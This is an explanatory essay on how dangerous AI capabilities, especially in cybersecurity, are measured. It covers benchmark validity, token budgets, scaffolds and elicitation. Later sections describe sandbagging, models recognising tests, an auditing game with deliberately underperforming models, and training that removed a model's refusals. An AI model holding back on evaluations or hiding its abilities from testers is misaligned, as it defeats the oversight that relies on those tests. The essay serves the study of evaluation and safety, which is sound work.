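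For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Datasets that happened to be easily available supplied all the tasks for 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the tasks for another 27.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

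The reviewers also found tasks that, like Cooling Tower, tested unrelated skills. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, and a model may get the format wrong even when it can solve the problem. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries. They also give an example of how a convenient source of questions can narrow a test. Questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model does with larger numbers.

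The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The sample consists of academic benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024, not the suites that institutes and developers use to test for dangerous capabilities. Those suites may be better, because their designers start from a particular threat, but the review provides no evidence either way.

One remedy is to combine several tests of the same ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that many separate measurements should give a better estimate than any one flawed benchmark. Combining tests helps when their flaws differ. If every range for industrial attacks began with the same difficult IT section, averaging their results would not remove that flaw.

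### The case for a narrow suite

One advantage of a narrow suite is that testers can keep it the same. If they changed the tasks with every new model, they couldn't tell whether a higher score came from the model or the tasks. AISI keeps a simple scaffold and a low token limit on its narrow suite so that it can compare models over time, even though it knows this understates what they can do.

A narrow suite also saves work when testers have little time. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the speaker says the institute chose automated tasks early on partly because it often had only a short period of access to a model before release. Even automated tests take time. A METR time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should take a day in theory but usually take at least one or two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need repair and people have to check for cheating. The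 computing is often cheap by comparison. A 100-million-token attempt on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder. A narrow suite therefore mainly saves the labour of building and checking tasks.

The strongest statistical argument for a narrow suite is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks across 39 models.

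Such results have encouraged researchers to summarise a model's ability as a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for placing model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, and Epoch uses it for its Capabilities Index. If one general ability explained most scores, a few well-chosen tasks could stand in for many.

### How far a few tasks can stand in for many

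With a correlation of 0.73, the ranking on one benchmark accounts for about half of the variation in the ranking on another (0.73² ≈ 0.53). A tester who predicted a model's rank on the second benchmark from its rank on the first would typically make errors about 68% as large as those of a tester who knew nothing about the model.

Even that probably overstates the agreement between current models. Some of the benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI notes that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any test. Before a release, testers usually want to compare a new model with its recent rivals. If the scores of those models on the first benchmark vary only half as much as in the full set, the standard adjustment for a restricted range reduces a correlation of 0.73 to about 0.47. (This treats the rank correlation as an ordinary one, so the figure is only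 a guide.)

Model size may produce some of the correlation as well. Kearns analysed public leaderboard results and found that the dominant factor behind the scores appeared to be a proxy for model size. When he modelled size separately, he could predict scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. Researchers also disagree on how many underlying abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found three with another that found one.

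Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single general component explained about half of the variation in scores. Models scored high on a second, weaker component if they were good at using computers to carry out tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The statistical support for this second component was borderline, but the pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding.

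According to the essay, the general component may reflect one deep ability that improves performance on everything, or many separate abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, though the essay takes the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities. If the abilities are separate, a developer could improve one dangerous skill without much effect on tests of the others, and a narrow suite of safety tests would miss the improvement.

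Correlation between tests also doesn't show whether models reach a capability threshold, because it only compares how the tests rank them. Two tests could rank every model identically even if all the models passed one and failed the other. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Even within cybersecurity, The Decoder reported, AISI found that openly released models were about four months behind the best closed ones on its headline measure but about seven months behind on "The Last Ones".

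Testers can convert scores on one test into expected scores on another if enough models have taken both. Epoch AI has done this for the benchmarks in its index by fitting curves to the scores. Testers can't do the same for a dangerous task that no model has attempted, because there are no scores to fit. In its correlation study, Epoch sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the study offers little guidance on whether a coding score predicts skill at attacking industrial equipment or planning work in a biology laboratory.

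It is therefore reasonable to use a few tasks to rank models and to decide which ones need broader testing first. Results on those tasks are much weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold, especially when its general ability is close to that of models that have already crossed it.

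## How does the amount of computing allowed change the result?

When an attempt uses up its token budget, the scaffold stops it and the testers record a failure, whether the model was making no progress or was one command away from the flag. Statisticians call such results censored. The testers know that the model did not finish within, say, 2.5 million tokens, but not whether it would have finished with 3 million or never. Budgets run out faster than their size suggests because they usually count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and the model rereads the record of its work at every step.

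One long attempt also shows whether the model would have succeeded under a shorter limit. If a model first finds the flag after 7 million tokens, that attempt counts as a failure at every limit below 7 million and a success at every limit above it. Averaging over many attempts gives a capability curve, which plots the success rate against the token limit. This method assumes that a model works the same way whatever its limit. In a note on ways to measure model ability, METR (2026) points out that someone who expects to work for a day plans differently from someone who expects to work for a week, though it is unclear how large this effect is. A model that knows it has only 2 million tokens might do better than the first 2 million tokens of a long attempt would suggest.

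A fixed token limit tends to cut off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a skilled person would need for each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. The tokens rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated 20-hour attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are best treated as rough, because they rise faster than the exponent implies. Going from one hour to a 40-hour week should multiply the tokens by only 13 to 40.

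Token use is also only loosely linked to difficulty for individual tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use with experts' difficulty ratings on 500 software tasks. Of the tasks rated at more than an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. A tight token limit will therefore cut off some short tasks and leave some long ones unaffected.

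### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much the usual limits on computing lead evaluators to underestimate models. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions. The model could keep submitting answers in both conditions, but in one the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The researchers added earlier AISI results on two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took all seven benchmarks. The cyber results cover only the condition with feedback.

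The table gives the average gain when the budget rises from the highest in common use to the limit in the study. The fourth column rescales each gain to a tenfold increase in budget, assuming that every doubling adds the same amount. A curve counts as flat if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase when it reached the limit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → study limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Where the curves flattened |
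|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Early for the two oldest models; most later ones still rising |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 | All six still rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 | Mostly between the usual budget and the limit |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 | Mixed |
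| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 | All six within the usual budget |
| AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks | limit of 50 million | not reported | – | All ten still rising |
| "The Last Ones" | limit of 100 million | not reported | – | Three of five still rising |

Scores on TerminalBench and HealthBench both rose by about a point or less, but for different reasons. The TerminalBench limit was only 37% above the usual budget, so we'd expect a small gain even if scores rise steeply with compute. On HealthBench, the score barely changed even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, much more than the table shows, because it measured from a budget of 1 million tokens, well below what public leaderboards already allow.

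The averages are imprecise. The FrontierMath set had only twelve tasks, so the average gain of 11.7 points is between one and two extra tasks per model, and the gain varied widely between models.

On "The Last Ones", results for the oldest and newest models both levelled off as the computing allowance grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently could get no further, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model has reached the limit of its ability or that the test has few steps left for it to complete.

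Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On the capture-the-flag tasks, ranking the models by release date gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by how steeply their scores rose with budget. Most of the improvement came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less came from using fewer tokens. A limit that was adequate for last year's model may therefore hide more of what this year's model can do, which affects pre-release tests because they are always run on new models.

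Readers often can't check for this problem. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources of results on these seven benchmarks gave no token limit.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A budget of 50 million tokens allows one attempt of 50 million tokens or ten attempts of 5 million each. Making ten attempts raises the chance of at least one success, but only if 5 million tokens is enough to finish the task.

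McFadyen and colleagues compared using a token budget on one attempt with splitting the same total across several. Splitting it across ten attempts raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The gains were only 3 to 6 points on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, where the model works through many steps with tools. Splitting began to help at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but the threshold on SWE-Bench Pro was at least 23 million. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split.

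The HealthBench result shows that a flat curve for long attempts doesn't rule out gains from using the same number of tokens differently. But those gains only help someone who can pick out the good answer, and a patient given ten pieces of medical advice may not be able to.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives more reason to split large budgets across sessions. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long attempt the scaffold periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary, a step called compaction. After the first few compactions, coding agents improved no faster than they would have by starting again and keeping the best result. The best number of parallel sessions rose with the budget. The strongest human contestants on the same programming problems kept improving and overtook the agents within days.

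This may not carry over to a network attack, where each step depends on access gained in the previous one and starting over loses that access. A sensible test would make each attempt long enough to finish the task, then use any remaining computing budget for repeat attempts.

### Telling the model when it is right

Feedback during a test can make a model look better than it would be in use. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether it was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without). On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

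The scoring was lenient even without feedback. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as solved if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

Whether it is fair to give a model feedback during a test depends on the threat. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked, so telling a model that it has found the flag is reasonably realistic. Someone following a laboratory protocol may not learn that a step was wrong until the experiment fails, and perhaps not even then. A score that relied on instant correction would overstate how much the model could help that person.

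### What larger budgets found in cyber tests

AISI and Irregular had already studied this in cybersecurity. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran some of its private tasks on models released up to and including November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the loop in which the model acts. Older and newer models both did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones kept improving for longer as the budget grew. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so those tasks would have counted as unsolved in a test capped at 10 million.

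Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. We would expect this pattern if as many tasks needed 5 to 10 million tokens as needed 10 to 20 million, and so on for each doubling.

AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so under the rule the success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, it would fall to zero at about 1 million tokens and reach 50% at about 650 million. The rule can't hold indefinitely in either direction, because success rates must stay between 0% and 100%.

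A small number of attempts is more likely to miss a capability when the token budget is also low. If those percentages applied to a single task, five attempts would all fail 77% of the time at 2 million tokens and 17% of the time at 50 million.

Longer attempts need not be expensive. At the 50-million limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, because many stopped well before the limit. At $10 each, running the full suite five times would cost about $3,550. Until late 2025, testers had a good reason to set tight limits, because extra budget rarely changed the result. Models lost track of their work and recovered badly from mistakes.

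### How the limit changes the trend

AISI uses time horizons measured at 2.5 million tokens to estimate how quickly cyber ability is growing. From these measurements, it estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

The institute later recalculated the horizons for larger token budgets. At the frontier, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The trend across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

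A higher limit makes the trend steeper only if newer models gain by a larger factor than older ones, as they did here. If it multiplied every model's horizon by seven, each point on the usual logarithmic chart would move up by the same distance and the doubling time would stay the same. A slope 60% steeper divides the doubling time by 1.6, which would turn 4.7 months into about 2.9, though this is only a guide because the two estimates cover different periods. Anyone forecasting from scores measured under a low limit would therefore underestimate both the current level and the speed of progress.

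The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and the estimate extends a fitted curve beyond the data. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI said that without the 2.5-million limit, success rates are too high to calculate time horizons. The low limit therefore also keeps the test hard enough to tell models apart.

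Other published horizons depend on budgets too. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus estimated the horizons of two leading models at about three hours. Lyptus used a 50% success rate and a budget of 2 million tokens, so its figure isn't directly comparable with either of AISI's.

### Where more computing helps little

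The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from software. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a limit of 8 million tokens in the Claude Code scaffold, then raised it to 32 million because the model's performance curve hadn't clearly flattened. In a preliminary measurement, the time horizon barely changed. This was one model in one scaffold, but a fourfold increase in the limit should have been enough to show a rise like the one in AISI's cyber tests.

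More tokens may also fail to help when a model needs a different approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with improving other AI models. On school-level mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents spent the extra tokens refining their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one.

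AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes, as in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity. That would explain the HealthBench result, where the model had no tools and couldn't test its advice, but not METR's result, because software is easy to test. Perhaps the model in METR's test had already solved most of the tasks it could solve by persisting.

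Testers can judge whether a higher token limit might help by checking why attempts ended, because it can't help an attempt that ends before reaching the limit. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. With feedback, that rule ended at least 86% of the unsolved attempts on every non-cyber benchmark except TerminalBench. On TerminalBench, 39% of the unsolved attempts ran out of tokens, so a higher limit could have helped more there.

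### Deciding when to stop

Testers can't keep doubling the budget forever, so they need a rule for stopping. They could base it on cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In one example from Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a model attempted a challenge involving the misuse of a cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, so a success cost $3.81 ÷ 0.017, or about $224. On a second challenge, moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either, provided they can retry without consequences. Cost per success matters less where one failed attempt would alert the defenders.

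If a model never succeeds, testers can still estimate a lower limit on its cost per success, though not an upper one. By the rule of three, n straight failures put the success rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the total spent. After $10,000 of failed attempts under the same conditions, it is at least about $3,300. Irregular recommends stating the amount spent on every unsolved task, since we learn very little from a task abandoned after $2.

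AISI and Irregular also suggest using this measure to choose the token limit. If the limit is very low, almost no attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. If it is very high, testers keep paying for attempts that went wrong much earlier. The limit with the lowest cost per success is in between, and AISI says it can give a good estimate of capability without overspending.

The limit that minimizes tokens per success may be far too low to show everything a model can do, though. In AISI's illustration, if the logarithmic rule held throughout, that limit would be about 3 million tokens. Only 8% of attempts would succeed, and each success would use about 36 million tokens in total. At a limit of 50 million, 30% would succeed, at about 130 million tokens per success. A tester who stopped at 3 million would miss every task that needs more. Tokens per success is therefore more useful for estimating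 what an attacker would pay than for finding out which tasks a model can do at all.

AISI is working on a rule for the second purpose, the minimum informative budget. Testers would raise the budget and check whether the model's reach, the set of tasks it can solve, has stopped growing. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if at least two of five attempts solve it, which excludes most lucky successes.

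The largest useful computing budget won't stay fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance flattened at some budget in every release period it examined, but that this budget grew over time. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

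Results can also stay flat as the token limit rises, then improve at higher limits. Someone who raised the limit on "The Last Ones" from 5 million tokens to 10 million would have seen no completed attack at either limit, and might have concluded that more computing didn't help. The attack's 20-hour length was a reason to start with a much higher limit.

The same problem affects tools that decide how many repeats to run. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces software that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This could free up computing for longer attempts, but testers would still have to choose an adequate token limit first. If the limit is too low for a task, every attempt will fail and the estimate will look stable at zero.

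## How do the tester's methods and the model's own effort change the result?

A model with a generous token budget will still fail a task if it lacks a tool it needs, misreads the instructions or refuses to try. Every score describes a model run in one particular way, and another way of running it might do better. The elicitation gap measures how much better:

elicitation gap = (highest S(m) for any method m in M) − S(m₀)

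M is the set of methods a realistic user could apply, m₀ is the method the testers used, and S(m) is the model's average score over many runs with method m. (A single run of each method won't do, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.)

The gap between a model's test score and what users can get from it depends on how much access they have. Suppose a model scores 20% with a plain prompt, a good scaffold would raise that to 45%, and further training on similar tasks would raise it to 60%. If a company offers the model only through its own website, users can build the scaffold but can't train the model, so the gap is 25 points. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can train it further and the gap is 40 points.

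Testers can't calculate the gap exactly, because they would have to try every method in M. Finding a better method only tells them its minimum size. For example, the Naptime scaffold added 66 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows, so the original test's gap was at least 66 points for any user who could build something similar. If nobody finds a better method, either the gap is small or the search was too limited.

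### A tester who stands in for the user

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes one way to make the problem manageable, called the "bounding adversary". For the test, the developer replaces the users it doesn't trust with testers who are at least as good at getting dangerous work out of the model. If the testers fail, those users should fail too. The test then gives an upper limit on what those users could do, though not on what anyone could ever do.

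Whether testers are a fair substitute for human users depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors. They would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and each would probably be more skilled. The community of open-source programmers is much larger than any such team, but testers can also use the better methods those programmers publish.

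This comparison can go out of date as new scaffolds appear. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can repeat the tests as methods improve, and restrict access if the results get worse. It can't do this once the weights are public or stolen. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could produce a bounding adversary for the whole machine-learning research community.

AISI considers three ways in which users differ: their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, the subject knowledge they need to write prompts and judge answers, and the computing they can afford. A test team might be ahead of a hostile government's laboratory in the first and behind it in the other two. In that case, however good the team's scaffolds are, the team is not a bounding adversary for that laboratory.

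### Prompts, repeated answers and tools

The research AISI cited on the gains from elicitation techniques is now mainly of historical interest. Before releasing models, developers have begun training them to reason step by step and use tools, so a new model already has some of the abilities testers used to add. Recent measurements of these gains vary widely by method and subject.

The simplest method is to change the prompt. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested models on simulated networks, giving them a goal and a login key either with or without a rough plan. Without the plan, a small version of GPT-5 broke into the easiest network in 2 of 30 trials and never broke into the others. With the plan, it broke into that network consistently and three others at least occasionally, including one that no earlier model had broken into.

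A plan gives away part of the solution, so these results describe the model working with a user who already knows roughly what to do. They are the right results for judging the threat from a skilled hacker who wants to save time, but they overstate the danger from a novice who couldn't have written the plan.

Another method is to draw several answers and pick one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) contains the most thorough recent measurements. In that study, OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it. On a multiple-choice biology test, taking the most common of several answers didn't improve the score. In cybersecurity tests, letting the model propose several next commands and choose the best improved results only slightly.

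Repeating whole attempts until one works can achieve more, but it may take many attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks at least once. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. But even a modest increase in attempts can change a result. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can browse and run programs, failed all 16 attempts on one simulated network, then succeeded once when OpenAI ran 30 trials. A model that succeeds on average once in 30 attempts has a 58% chance of failing 16 in a row.

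Tools can add abilities that no prompt will bring out, since a model without a web browser can't look anything up, but their value depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their model's improvement in biology to web browsing and the removal of refusals. In cybersecurity, browsing hardly mattered. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and it found something helpful by browsing in only 4%. Testers who provide a browser also have to block sites that contain the answers, or they will be measuring how well the model can find posted solutions.

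### One model in two scaffolds

A change of scaffold can alter a model's score even when the tools stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context during a long task.

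The model had not improved between the two scores, so the 37-point difference is good evidence of how much a scaffold can affect a score. This benchmark doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, so the difference is not evidence about them. A model exploring an unfamiliar environment depends heavily on remembering what it has already tried, so the effect may be smaller on tasks that take only a few steps.

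ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because a common scaffold allows fair comparisons between companies' models. The higher score is the right one for estimating capability, provided that users can get the same features. Testers who ran only the common scaffold would rank models soundly but leave a large elicitation gap.

### GPT-5 and the hacking agent

Another scaffold case is much harder to interpret. In its August 2025 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had modest cyber skills. The main version, gpt-5-thinking, solved none of the simulated networks without help, much like the earlier model o3. Eight days later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported that in a test on live systems, their company's automated hacking agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time with GPT-5 as with its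 previous models. The median number of steps it needed to build an attack fell from 24 to 17.

XBOW's scaffold has tools built for language models, separate agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw, and a coordinator that decides which leads to follow. De Moor and Ziegler argue that this scaffold brought out skill that OpenAI's tests had missed. But their experiment doesn't measure what the scaffold adds, because they changed only the model and kept the scaffold the same.

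| | OpenAI's scaffold and simulated networks | XBOW's scaffold and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | o3: no network solved unaided | Mix of Claude Sonnet and Gemini: 55% |
| GPT-5 | gpt-5-thinking: no network solved unaided | 79% |

The two columns differ in scaffold, tasks and the earlier model used for comparison. Isolating the scaffold's effect would require running GPT-5 in both scaffolds on the same targets with the same token budget, and XBOW didn't report such a run. XBOW sells the agent, chose which results to publish, and had no outside party check them.

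If XBOW's results are accurate, GPT-5 could find real flaws in live systems when it had good support, so its failure on OpenAI's networks does not show the most that someone able to build a similar agent could achieve with it. The results also suggest that how useful a new model is depends on its scaffold. GPT-5 looked about as good as o3 in OpenAI's tests, but de Moor and Ziegler say o3 had never been much use in their system.

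OpenAI's results contain another sign that its tests understated the larger version of GPT-5. The small version solved a network that the larger version never did. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger version typically produced shorter solutions. If so, the larger version's score of zero partly reflects how it approached the task, and a prompt or scaffold that kept it working longer might have raised the score.

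Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, also tested gpt-5-thinking before release. It allowed 50 turns per challenge and used techniques meant to get the most out of the model. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It solved several that o3 had failed, which fits XBOW's claim that the model was a real advance. Irregular still concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Four hard challenges is a small sample, but a model that could solve half of such challenges would fail all four only about 6% of the time.

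Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* reports that the model sometimes failed because it identified the right path but didn't take it. It either didn't expect the path to work or pursued simpler ideas instead. A coordinator that makes agents follow up every promising lead might correct this weakness. That would explain how Irregular and XBOW could both be right about the same model, although neither tested the explanation. Irregular did its work at OpenAI's request, so it wasn't entirely independent either.

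### Removing refusals and training for the task

The most demanding methods change the model itself. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker who has expertise in machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers, and ran it on the system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

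The testers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, with little or no loss in performance on a general science test. On one set of long biology questions, the released model had scored zero because it always refused. The retrained version scored above the experts' baseline of 20%.

The researchers then tried to raise the model's skill in each area. For biology, they combined specialist questions with training in web browsing. The final model matched or slightly exceeded other open-weight models on most tests. OpenAI had judged its o3 model to be below its "High" threshold. The final model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

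For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on a separate set of harder ones. Its score rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. Without hints, it never succeeded on the simulated networks before or after training. The researchers also tried training it on a stronger model's successful attempts. None of the additional methods in cybersecurity raised the score by more than four percentage points.

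The model's failures suggest why the training did so little. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches. These are weaknesses in carrying out any long task, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on such tasks. The model had also never refused a request in the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not help.

These results are somewhat reassuring about tests that don't include fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of tasks). In biology, testers with a helpful-only version of the model and a web browser could probably have found most of the gain without fine-tuning. In cybersecurity, leaving out fine-tuning would have hidden very little. But testing only the released version, with its refusals in place, would have given a badly wrong result in biology.

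But this was one model, and the training may not have been as effective as it could have been. The datasets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were simple, and Wallace and colleagues cite research in which more elaborate ones improved performance. They also didn't retrain the rival open models they used for comparison, so they may have underestimated what people could already do without gpt-oss. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

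If a serious effort to train a model on a task barely raises its score, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a low score from prompting alone. How much stronger depends on whether the training would have raised the score of a model that had the ability but wasn't showing it.

### Why a model might hold back

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, or underperform without recognising the test, for example if a developer has trained it to do badly on certain subjects. The combination worries researchers most, because a model that recognises tests could do badly on them and perform at full strength afterwards.

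Redwood Research treats sandbagging as one of several reasons a model might underperform. Even a helpful-only version might retain some aversion to harmful tasks. A model might also imitate what a person would do when a less human approach would work better. On one research benchmark, for instance, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, and training them to copy people might have made them perform worse.

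Helpful-only training should remove a general reluctance, because developers can include dangerous tasks and reward compliance. It may not remove underperformance confined to a few important tasks that never come up in training. But if a model hid an ability by doing badly on only a few tasks, the drop might stand out against its other results, and if it did badly on many, ordinary training would probably correct the problem. Redwood Research notes that a drop is harder to spot in unusual skills, such as fooling a monitoring system, because testers don't know what score to expect.

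Testers can respond by training the model on the dangerous task itself, so that underperforming lowers its reward. To avoid simply teaching the skill, they train on some tasks and test on others. This only works if the model holds back on the training tasks too. Suppose testers randomly split ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model holds back on only one. That task has an even chance of ending up in the test set, in which case training would never penalize the model for holding back on it.

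### An exercise in finding hidden ability

Researchers can study sandbagging by training a model to perform below its ability unless a trigger appears in its instructions. Because they know the trigger, they can check what the model is able to do. Earlier experiments, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues, used such models to study whether testers could recover hidden ability.

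*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by AISI and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. The other three were normal apart from harmless quirks designed to look suspicious, such as switching languages. A second team had to work out which models were holding back.

In the first phase, that team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were deliberately underperforming and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. The underperformance was convincing because the models had learned to imitate a weaker model. Software that looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity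 did better than reading transcripts, but the quirks also triggered it.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test question restored the full performance of every model that was holding back. The team found the one such model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training also improved some of the normal models.

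A tester who wants to know whether a model can do a task needs the highest score the model can reach, so restoring performance matters more than finding out what lowered it. The improvement in normal models doesn't undermine this, because one example is unlikely to teach a model much about a subject. The gain probably came from ability that the original test had failed to bring out. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution.

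However, training on other tasks didn't reliably restore performance, and neither did training against refusals. Testers therefore need a correct example of the kind of task they are testing. This is easy to get for a biology question with a known answer, but much harder for a 20-hour network attack that no model has completed, although a human expert could supply a demonstration. Outside testers also need permission to train the model.

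It is also unclear how well the result would carry over to a model that chose to hold back. Trained-in sandbagging may be easier to undo than a strategy the model reasoned its way to, because a model with a strategy might adapt to the training meant to undo it. But such a model might also reveal its plan in its written reasoning, which the models in the contest did not do. Both models that held back came from the same base model, Llama 3.3, and the tests had clear right answers. With only ten models across a practice game and the main game, Taylor and colleagues don't estimate how often testers would catch a sandbagging model.

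### Do models hold back without such training?

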